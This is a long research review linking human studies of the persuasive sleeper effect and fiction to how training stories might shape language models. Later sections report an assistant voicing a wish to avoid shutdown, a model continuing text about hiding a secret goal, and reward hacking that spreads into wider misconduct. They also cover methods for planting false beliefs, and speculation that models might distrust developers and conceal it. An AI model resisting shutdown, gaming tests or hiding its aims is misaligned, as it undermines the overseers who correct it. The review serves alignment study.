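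The earlier experiments took place in sessions of an hour or less, but the last one, which repeated an experiment by Gruder and colleagues, lasted six weeks. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. Some of them then read a note from the magazine's editor saying that a new study had shown the article's conclusion was false. Six weeks later, an interviewer telephoned the students for what sounded like an unrelated "University Interest Survey" and reached 294 of the 400.

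Students who read the warning after the article started out with views close to those of students who had read no such article. Over the six weeks they moved significantly towards the article's view, while students who read the warning first did not. Students who read the article without any warning were the most persuaded at first, but this effect fell significantly over the same period. Hardly anyone (8.4%) could recall what the editor's note had said.

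The experiment used only one topic, which may have been favourable. Gruder and colleagues had not found the effect with a second article, which argued against letting drivers turn right at a red light. Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that their strong result would have been weaker if averaged over many topics.

### When a warning fades faster than the message

Pratkanis and colleagues proposed that differential decay explains the sleeper effect. They treated the discounting cue as a second message that counters the first. Both lose influence over time, as messages normally do, and a sleeper effect appears if they are about equally strong at first and the cue fades faster. If the effect instead came from people losing the mental link between a message and its source, the order of the two should not matter much.

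The idea that a warning can lose influence faster than the article it follows draws on a 1959 study by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, who gave people two opposing messages in quick succession. The second message had more influence initially, but the first had more later. A warning after an article behaves like the second message. A warning before the article may lead people to argue with the article as they read, so that it never has much effect. People are also more likely to remember the article and the warning together when the warning comes first.

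A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose an article raises agreement by 16 points on a 100-point scale and loses half its remaining effect every four weeks. A warning after it lowers agreement by W points and loses half its effect every week. After t weeks, agreement differs from the control group's by:

16 × ½^(t/4) − W × ½^t

The table compares readers who saw no warning (W = 0), a strong one (W = 16) and a weak one (W = 4).

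| Weeks after reading | No warning | Strong warning | Weak warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Readers who saw the strong warning show an absolute sleeper effect. Their agreement rises from zero to a peak of about 7.6 points in the third week, then declines. A researcher who measured them only at two weeks and eight weeks would see a fall and miss the effect. Readers who saw the weak warning show only a relative sleeper effect, since their agreement falls but gets closer to that of unwarned readers. If the effects of the article and the strong warning faded at the same rate, they would keep cancelling each other out and agreement would stay at zero.

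In this model, warned readers never come to agree with the article more than unwarned readers do, because the article's influence weakens throughout and the sleeper effect only restores influence that the warning had suppressed. After six weeks, agreement among the unwarned students had fallen so far that it was no longer significantly above the warned students' starting point. The model therefore leaves little room for the rise in agreement that Pratkanis and colleagues reported among the warned students. They argued that the measurement was imprecise enough to allow for it. That is reasonable, but the rise is also imprecise, since it came from only 54 warned students.

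### How large the sleeper effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, with an average gap of more than two weeks between the first and last measurements. Over that time, people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded by about 0.08 standard deviations, with a plausible range from just above zero to about 0.15. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, the average effect of a story measured straight away was 0.27. The average study had only 27 people in the group that received the cue, too few to reliably detect even an effect of 0.2, which helps to explain why so many attempts to find the effect failed.

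The average mixes favourable and unfavourable conditions. The increase was larger when both the message and the cue had a strong effect at first, and when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message and received the cue after it. In one of the pooled experiments, by Joseph Priester and colleagues, agreement rose by 0.61 standard deviations among people who enjoy thinking and fell by 0.17 among people who do not. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change, so the pattern across studies is better evidence than this contrast.

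Nearly all the messages were written arguments for one side of an issue, usually a page or two long. Readers absorbed in fiction are believed to think less carefully about arguments, so if fiction also produces a sleeper effect, it probably does so through something other than careful thought.

### Does fiction become more persuasive?

Appel and Richter (2007) argued in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* that a story's persuasive effect grows after reading. Readers know that a novel may contain invented claims, so the genre could serve as a discounting cue, a reason to give those claims less weight. Transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, could leave a vivid memory of the content and a weaker memory of where it came from. Marsh and colleagues had already found some evidence that memory for the source fades. People could usually say which facts came from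 a story soon after reading it, but they were less accurate a week later.

Appel and Richter recruited 81 people at the University of Cologne. They translated "The Kidnapping", a story from earlier American experiments, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story. The result was about 6,300 words long and had two versions. In each, the characters made eight true and eight false claims about the real world, and the claims that were true in one version were false in the other. For example, a character would claim in one version that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and in the other that it weakens them. Fifty-eight people read one of the two versions, and 23 read an excerpt from an unrelated novel. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale in the first session, and the other half did so about two weeks later.

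The table gives the difference from the control group, in points on that scale. A negative number means readers agreed less with the truth.

| What the story said | Soon after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| True claims | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The false claims clearly had an effect at both times. The effect after two weeks was about 180% of the initial effect, whereas ordinary decay would have left less than 100%. But Appel and Richter did not report a separate test of whether the effect of the false claims had grown. A rough calculation from their published standard errors puts the increase at 0.27 points, give or take about 0.18, which chance could easily produce.

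The significant result was that the difference between true and false claims grew from 0.34 to 0.76 points. More than a third of that growth came from the true claims. It is fair to count them as a sign of the story's influence, since readers who believed the story would also agree more with the true things it said. But Appel and Richter had expected the true claims to have no effect, and their conclusion was about the false ones.

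Appel and Richter also asked people how certain they were of their answers. Readers were less certain than the control group straight after reading false claims and about as certain two weeks later, as if they had absorbed the claims into what they knew. But the change in certainty did not differ significantly between true and false claims (p = 0.32). The experiment did not check whether readers had doubted the claims because of the genre, or whether they had later forgotten the genre. Appel and Richter suggested reminding people of the source when asking for their beliefs, which should remove a sleeper effect if forgetting the source had caused it.

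There are reasons to doubt that a story's effect grows because people forget it was fiction. Readers usually know that a book is a novel before they open it, and Pratkanis and colleagues found no reliable sleeper effect when people were given a reason to discount a message before they read it. In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fiction did not reliably change how much it persuaded people. If the label barely reduces a story's influence, forgetting the label can't increase that influence much. The effect could still grow for other reasons, perhaps because people keep thinking about the characters.

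Oschatz and Marker (2020) meta-analyzed 14 studies in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. Each study compared people who encountered one story with people who received a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and measured the outcome immediately and again later. The delays ranged from one day to 180 days and averaged about two months. Appel and Richter's experiment was one of the 14, so the meta-analysis is not completely independent of that experiment.

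Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 later, and the increase could easily be due to chance. The advantage was similar at both times for attitudes (0.17 and 0.19) and intentions (0.16 and 0.13). Stories had no clear advantage at either time for beliefs, which Appel and Richter had measured. Fictional stories alone had an advantage of 0.07 at first and 0.08 later, neither clearly above zero. Transportation helped explain the immediate advantage but not the later one.

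These figures describe the gap between stories and other messages, and that gap can stay the same while both lose influence. Oschatz and Marker concluded that both kinds of message probably erode together. They also found that the gap was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 standard deviations per day. Over two months that comes to 0.12, which is most of the average advantage, though they called the daily figure close to zero. The studies differed in other ways, so the longer delay may not be the cause. Even so, they seem too confident in concluding that the advantage lasts up to six months.

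Six years after the Cologne experiment, a paper by Appel and Mara (2013) on the trustworthiness of fictional characters cited two further studies as evidence that fiction's influence can be "quite durable". This is a weaker claim than saying the influence grows over time, and the evidence supports it better. A story can still affect readers after two weeks, but nobody has firmly established that the effect is usually stronger by then.

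### Drama and personal stories outside the laboratory

People don't always act on their beliefs, so a reader in Cologne who doubts the benefits of exercise may still go running. Field experiments come closer to measuring what people do, and they often last longer. They also expose people to much more story than a single reading does, or combine the story with a conversation.

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a year-long experiment in Rwanda, where the 1994 genocide had killed hundreds of thousands of people. One group listened to a radio soap opera set in two fictional Rwandan communities, with messages about prejudice, violence and trauma. The control group listened to one about health. Because both groups heard a drama, the experiment tested the effect of the story's content, not whether stories work better than other messages.

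The first soap opera changed how listeners behaved and what they thought other people considered normal or acceptable. The changes concerned marriage between groups, open disagreement, trust, empathy, cooperation and recovery from trauma. But it did little to change listeners' personal beliefs. For example, a listener might come to think that neighbours accept mixed marriages, and act accordingly, while still privately disapproving of such marriages. Paluck found signs that emotion and group discussion played a part, and proposed that programmes against prejudice focus on communicating social norms.

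If people can change their behaviour without changing their beliefs, a questionnaire about beliefs would miss some of a story's influence. The Rwandan experiment lasted a year, and people kept listening throughout, so we can't tell from it how long the changes would last after the drama ended.

An experiment in southern Nigeria measured the effects of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV, after a clearer delay. J-PAL, a research centre for field experiments on poverty, lists a sample of 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 and 80 screening locations. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, 2019) reported that people who had watched the drama were twice as likely to get tested for HIV eight months later. Their knowledge and attitudes had improved, and fewer of the women had sexually transmitted diseases.

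This is the strongest evidence here that a story can have a lasting effect on behavior. The drama also taught viewers about HIV, however, so the effect can't be attributed to the story form alone. Viewers who said they were more involved in the story showed larger effects, which fits transportation theory. But as in most of Green and Brock's experiments, the researchers did not assign people to be more or less involved.

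Banerjee and colleagues also tested the social explanation that Paluck favoured, by varying the social messages viewers received and who they watched with. Neither change produced significantly different results from the drama alone, so they concluded that the drama had mainly influenced viewers as individuals. The two experiments differ in country, subject and medium, and neighbours' opinions may matter less for getting an HIV test than for cooperating across an ethnic divide.

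Personal stories can also have small but lasting effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) describes three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Canvassers and voters shared their own experiences, and the canvassers avoided judging what they heard. In the first experiment, some conversations used only arguments, and these had no effect.

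According to PoliSciData, a teaching site for political science, the first experiment reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The reductions in the other two experiments were about 0.08 and 0.04. In the earlier comparison of two randomly chosen people, 0.08 corresponds to about 52%, barely better than chance. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, described in an article reposted on downes.ca, found that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

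Unlike a reader, the voter in such a conversation tells a story as well as hearing one, and may respond mainly to having a stranger listen without criticism. Kalla and Broockman later tried to separate these elements in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023). Their evidence favoured what they call perspective-getting, hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group, which is closer to reading a story than to telling one.

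## How a training story could change a model: the theories

The psychology of stories does not carry over to language models in several respects, including how to test whether an effect lasts. A researcher has to wait eight months to learn whether a television drama still affects its viewers eight months later. An AI developer would learn nothing from waiting, because a stored model does not change.

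### Where the human theories stop applying

A story's effect on a model does not fade with time. It weakens only when later training changes the same parameters, which may happen in an afternoon of training on customer-service conversations.

Later experience also weakens what people take from a message, as in the experiments where messages on similar topics quickly reduced each other's effects. But people can't stop reading, talking and thinking for six weeks, so human experiments can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of what people do during it. With a model, researchers can save a copy after it trains on the stories, train it further, and compare the two versions. Time alone can't produce a sleeper effect in a model, which could show one only if later training weakened a warning more than the story that came with it.

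Readers can doubt a story, but ordinary training has no separate step at which the model accepts or rejects a text. The model gives each possible next token a score, and training raises the score of the token that actually came next with a push equal to one minus that token's probability. In the story about Tern, the ferry program, the push is 0.80 if "left" had a probability of 0.20, and 0.05 if it had a probability of 0.95. An unexpected good deed therefore produces a larger immediate correction than an expected one, though that correction doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves elsewhere.

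Transportation is harder to apply to language models because psychologists measure it by readers' own ratings. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised stories about policy risks, still relied on such ratings. A language model can also produce a rating, but that would show only how it answers the question.

The nearest thing to a counterpart is *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which searched three small models for internal features that were more active when a text was more story-like, judged by its characters, sequence of events and the world it built. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of those examined. Disabling them made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for more story-like text (a correlation of 0.84, against 0.04 for random features). It also hurt story completion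 more than disabling random features did, but did not comparably harm answers to elementary science questions.

So these models do process stories somewhat differently from other text, but that is far from being absorbed in them. Many of the features seemed to respond to punctuation, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the components affect what a model learns from a story. An experiment could test this by training some models on stories that activate the features strongly and others on stories that activate them weakly, then comparing the models' behavior. Without such a test, transportation can't yet explain how stories change models.

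### Acting on something that is not in the prompt

Tern's story isn't in the prompt when a user asks an assistant to tidy up a server, so any effect it has on the assistant's behavior must come through the model's parameters. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context. For example, when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer immediately, a model replies "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined two facts from training, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year.

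For stories to shape a model's behavior, the model must be able to act on what it has read in a description. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. One, called Pangolin, was described as answering in German. The training text was not narrative and contained no examples of Pangolin answering in German. The test prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German.

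After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the figure rose to 17%. When the prompt gave only the name of Pangolin's maker, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best model did the right task 9% of the time. Small models learned to recite the descriptions well but were much worse at following them.

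These are old, weak models, and performance rose with size, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The need for variety is a more useful finding, because it suggests that a developer should write Tern's choice in hundreds of different ways instead of repeating one good story.

Most stories also leave the rule unstated. Evans describes an inductive form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model trains on many separate facts and infers the pattern behind them. A thousand stories in which no program copies itself could teach the rule in this way. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models and traces both sound generalisation and false conclusions to one tendency, which is to link concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. So if every well-behaved program in the stories runs a timetable, a model might also link good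 behaviour to timetables.

A model could also learn how a named assistant behaves without recognizing that it is that assistant. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this problem with Brad Pitt. Suppose he wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Their prompts avoided this problem by naming the chatbot that was to answer, or its maker, but an assistant working on a server gets no prompt saying that it is Tern.

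### Stories as evidence about the Assistant

The persona selection model is an account of how that gap might close. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining leaves a model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, including that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and reducing the weight of the others.

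This would explain some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked have gone on to express a wish to harm people. On this account, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training favours malicious characters in general. If the user's request asks for insecure code, the same code shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider change does not appear.

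Documents can also supply evidence, which is how Marks and colleagues interpret the Pangolin result. Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and they expect it to draw on AI characters it already knows, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. They are therefore interested in adding better ones, which they think matters most for traits that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory.

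A calculation with invented numbers shows how stories would work as evidence. Consider two hypotheses, that the Assistant is well behaved and that it is not. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the text if the Assistant is well behaved ÷ probability of the text if it is not)

If the odds of good behaviour start at 1 to 1, stories that favour it by a factor of 9 raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Later training that favours bad behaviour by a factor of 20, perhaps because it rewards cheating on tasks, lowers them to 9 to 20, or 31%. The table adds a control model trained without the stories and a second case in which the later training favours good behaviour.

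| Probability that the Assistant is well behaved | No stories | Stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| After training that divides the odds by 20 | 5% | 31% | 26 points |
| After training that multiplies the odds by 20 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

If the model always behaved according to these probabilities, it would retain about 66% of the effect in the first case and 11% in the second. But the stories multiply the odds by 9 in both cases. On a strict reading of the theory, later training only adds evidence and never erases any, and the order of the evidence makes no difference.

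The whole argument depends on the factor of 9, which assumes that a fictional character's conduct is evidence about the Assistant. But someone could have written Tern's story just as easily if the Assistant were a scoundrel. The factor would then be 1, and the stories would leave the probability at 50%. If the stories counted for a tenth as much on a logarithmic scale, the factor would be about 1.25. The probability would then be 55% after the stories and 6% after the hostile training, which is barely above the control's 5%.

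Adding more stories doesn't solve this by itself. A thousand stories could multiply the odds by 9 if each multiplied them by only 1.0022, but that calculation treats each story as independent evidence. A thousand variations on one plot by one language model are more like the same piece of evidence repeated.

Some evidence suggests the link exists. In work that Marks and colleagues review, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour of models trained on narrow misconduct. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the models were apparently using one representation for both those characters and the Assistant. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably never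 rewarded that goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

Both observations concern bad characters, and the paperclip example comes from essays and thought experiments as much as from fiction. Neither shows how much a good character in an invented story would influence a model. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answer differently about "Claude" and "you", which suggests that the link between character and model is incomplete even when they share a name.

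Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They think equating fine-tuning with updating on evidence is somewhat too strong, and they note that post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack. They also expect that much more post-training would give goals that belong to no character more chance to develop. Stories about characters might not affect such goals at all.

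### An early search for influential stories

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues, a team mainly at Anthropic, looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers from a model. They estimated how an answer would change if a given passage were added to the training data. Retraining the model for every passage would take far too much computation, so they calculated the estimate from the finished model.

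When asked whether it consented to being shut down, an early version of Anthropic's assistant answered, "I enjoy living and learning and would like to continue doing so". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential training passage found for this answer was science fiction in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay, followed by a passage about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue existing" in an article about coalition politics. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, adds that the influence of these English passages on Korean and Turkish versions of the exchange grew considerably with model size.

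This looks like stories shaping an AI's attitude to being shut down, and it helped make the idea plausible. But Grosse and colleagues also examined two answers in which the assistant spoke as a power-seeking AI, and the top passages for those were almost all articles about the dangers of AI, with hardly any fiction. They interpreted all three cases as imitation at an abstract level because they found no near-identical sentences in the training data.

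The method has serious limits. The team calculated influence on pretrained models, although the answers came from a fine-tuned one, and searched only a fraction of the training text. They also estimated the effect of small changes around the finished parameters, which they warned could miss larger reorganisations during training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, 2024) later found that such estimates perform poorly in most settings, partly because a change in parameters does not reliably correspond to a change in behaviour. The Hal passage is best treated as a lead, and training matched models with and without the stories is a much better test.

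### Will the early text or the late text win?

If stories do change a model, there are two opposing views of what later training will do to the change.

The first is elasticity, the idea that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derive it from the mathematics of data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a very large dataset and a small one, and then trains briefly on something else. Its fit to both gets worse, and in their theorem the damage is inversely proportional to size:

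size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiffer spring less. By this rule, the damage to a collection of 5 billion tokens would be a thousandth of the damage to one of 5 million. The effects of stories mixed into pretraining in bulk would be hard to remove, while those of a small set added afterwards would be lost first.

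In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had received more good examples started the second stage better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

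The second view is interference. All of a model's training acts on the same parameters, so new examples can overwrite the effects of old ones, and the latest and most direct examples should have the most influence. A post-training example in which the Assistant itself copies its files to a backup server should therefore affect what the Assistant does next more than a story about Tern from billions of tokens earlier.

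An early story could have a lasting effect indirectly, by affecting which actions a model tries and so which ones get rewarded. Berglund and colleagues saw something like this in a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that speaks German. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward for cheerfulness and a far larger one for German. It was soon answering in German 88% of the time, while a control that had not been trained on the descriptions never received the larger reward. Afterwards the trained model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The reward had overridden the descriptions, but only because the descriptions had led the model to it.

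Much of Ji and colleagues' evidence also fits interference. A model that turns unsafe after training on unsafe replies may be returning to its pretrained state, or it may just be learning from the latest examples. It is harder to explain by interference why models with more good examples ended up worse. But the theorem assumes the model learned all the datasets together, so it cannot show whether their order matters. Because of the cost, the researchers also did not follow elasticity through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

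Three experiments, each with a matched control model, would separate the two views more cleanly.

| Experiment | Result favouring elasticity | Result favouring interference |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same stories early in pretraining or just before post-training | The early stories keep more of their effect | The late stories keep more of their effect |
| Train the model to misbehave, then train it on neutral text | The story-trained model recovers its advantage over the control | The advantage does not come back |
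| Add a few hundred direct examples of misbehaviour | The story-trained model stays well ahead of the control | Both models soon misbehave about equally often |

The second experiment is the most telling, because neutral text contains no examples of good behaviour for a model to copy. If the advantage returned anyway, it must have survived somewhere in the parameters. Ordinary post-training is a weaker test, since it usually teaches good behaviour itself. (The pretraining experiments and the studies of later training and contrary examples, both still to come, test parts of these predictions.)

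## Whether models discount text marked as fiction or false

A sleeper effect requires a discounting cue, which initially weakens a message's influence. For a training story, the obvious cue is a line saying that the story is invented. If a model learns as much from the story with that line as without it, the line has suppressed no influence that later training could release. The closest experiments planted false factual claims, mostly through invented news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, so they are only indirect evidence about fiction.

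### How deeply a false claim takes hold

In *Believe It or Not*, researchers planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour in 2022. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that presented it as true, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

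They wanted to know how far a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in the usual way, which they called belief depth. ("Believe" here only means answering and acting as if a claim were true.) They measured it in three ways:

- **Use in distant inferences.** A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out.
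- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text repeating the claim, and had Claude argue with it over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They applied probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

The researchers also tried two simpler methods. Directly editing the parameters that link "cake" to "350°F" worked badly on nearly every test. A persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by Claude, got the model to use the claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Longer reasoning made little difference, and another model, Qwen3-32B, abandoned the claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10%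 of cases.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took hold less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how deeply the claim took hold.

Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, detected all but the most plausible planted claims. These probes relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some planted claims somewhat like suppositions. But the researchers caution that a model can represent a claim differently without treating it as false.

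*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found a sharper contrast between reading a false claim and training on it. When an ordinary model had the claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal activity, but they mostly did not when the model had trained on documents asserting the claim. The same researchers mention that models act on false facts more when the facts are in a narrative style, which is the only direct hint in this work about the effect of stories.

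### Believing without acting

A model can repeat a planted claim when asked about it and still make little use of it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content and then had them play a card game that depended on the same claims. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time, but their choices in the game shifted by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matched truthful text.

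Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe the same problem at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Their models could recall the planted information but often failed to bring it up in tests where it mattered. Writing documents that more closely resembled the test helped. This gives reason to doubt that a few thousand stories set in one context will affect how a model behaves in a very different one.

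The belief-depth tests don't measure whether a planted belief controls what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied this with reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat can become badly behaved more generally. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helped developers find flaws. The model then endorsed this view, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate.

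They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests to teach the model to cheat. Models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without reading them. If the models had deeply absorbed the belief, cheating should no longer have led to wider misconduct. A short instruction during reinforcement learning, saying that cheating was acceptable, did prevent the wider misconduct.

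Documents could create a new association. After reading that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat reasoned more in that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding an association is easier than overriding one, although they tested only one model and one training environment. If a model has already read a lot about machines that scheme, stories about well-behaved AI may have to override an association.

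### Labels saying that a document is false

The appendices of *Believe It or Not* contain the most direct test of whether models discount text marked as false. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version of the notice also listed which parts were false, and a third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The researchers also told the model to pretend that the claim was true, either at the top of a document or in the instructions for an example conversation.

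| What the researchers added | Plausible false claims | Claims contradicting basic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the document is false | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| A notice listing the false parts | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| An instruction to pretend, in a document | Weaker belief on one demanding test | No belief |
| An instruction to pretend, in conversations | No belief | No belief |

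When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily pointed to the disclaimer and said they were false. It could understand the disclaimers, but it apparently did not use this ability while learning from the documents. The students whom Marsh and Fazio warned about a story's mistakes did much the same.

The labels may still have had some effect that the result doesn't show, because plausible claims generally took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents and these models trained on 40,000. Even if a label cut what the model learned from each document by three quarters, 40,000 labelled documents might still have as much effect as 10,000 unlabelled ones. A reduction that large would probably have shown up on the hardest test, where scores kept rising with more documents, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Such a reduction would also help explain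 why the labels mattered for absurd claims, which need more documents to take hold.

The instruction to pretend worked much better in conversations. The researchers explain this by saying that the model learned to play a character who accepts the claim, while its ordinary character's beliefs stayed the same. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the persona selection model, in which training affects whichever character produced the text. A "fiction" heading may therefore matter less than whether the model treats the good behaviour as a role it was told to play.

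### Learning which sources to trust

The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the loss of authority may not have been the reason, because that rewrite changed much more of the text and often made it generic.

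An earlier experiment suggests that models can learn to discount a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. One-line definitions linked each alias to a name, and each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. One string always came before correct definitions and the other before wrong ones. The model could discover this only by comparing the definitions with separate questions and answers, such as one saying that xyz was a queen.

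The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to check them against. It later answered questions about these people better if their definitions had included the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. It disappeared when the strings had not predicted which definitions were correct.

The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable string, rather than to trust the reliable one. When asked directly for a person's name, it did even better with definitions that carried a string it had never seen than with those that carried the reliable string. The researchers could not explain this result, and it did not recur when they combined the two rounds of training.

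They also replaced the strings with plain "is" and "is not" and skipped the first round of training. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements on questions about who the alias referred to, but not on questions about details such as the country where the person had lived. So a denial inside a short sentence can have some effect, but not reliably.

These findings are compatible with the result that famous names made no difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a toy dataset in which the cue predicted the truth perfectly and using it helped the model predict other text. On the web, a respected institution's name is a much less reliable sign of truth, and learning a claim that appears in 40,000 documents helps a model predict them regardless of who is quoted. A model can learn to discount text that carries a particular cue, but ordinary pretraining does not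 seem to have taught Llama to do this strongly for names or disclaimers.

Models also have trouble ignoring an unreliable source in their prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gave models two sources to summarise and told them to disregard the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may well do better, but these failures make it less surprising that models don't filter sources during training, when nobody tells them to.

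### Could planted stories backfire?

Some critics of training on stories about good AI expect capable models to detect that the stories are artificial. Machine-written stories have a recognisable style, and their characters and events appear nowhere else in the training data. If models learn to treat doubtful sources differently, a model might store these stories apart from genuine text. Once post-training has given it a settled character, it could work out that its developers had tried to manipulate its beliefs about the world. It might then imitate the hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that his world is fake and rebels against those who built it. The critics fear that the model would become distrustful and learn to hide it.

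The first step of this argument has good support. When asked, the original Llama model rated many of the documents in *Believe It or Not* as highly synthetic. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic text, a pattern that a capable model would almost certainly notice.

There is less evidence that models discount the documents they recognise as synthetic. Llama learned from documents that it could recognise as synthetic, and training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the technique made no difference. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed planted claims at least as much as smaller ones. The critics can answer that learned discounting increased with model size in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, and that today's best models are far more capable than any of these. Developers also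 train on billions of tokens of synthetic text about AI, compared with about 20 million for each claim in *Believe It or Not*.

None of these experiments measured resentment or distrust of developers, so the last step is speculation. Defenders of the method argue that a model could just as easily resent ordinary post-training, which also deliberately changes its character. They add that a model would need to remember the stories in detail to resent anyone for them, and would have no obvious reason to single them out from the other synthetic text in its training.

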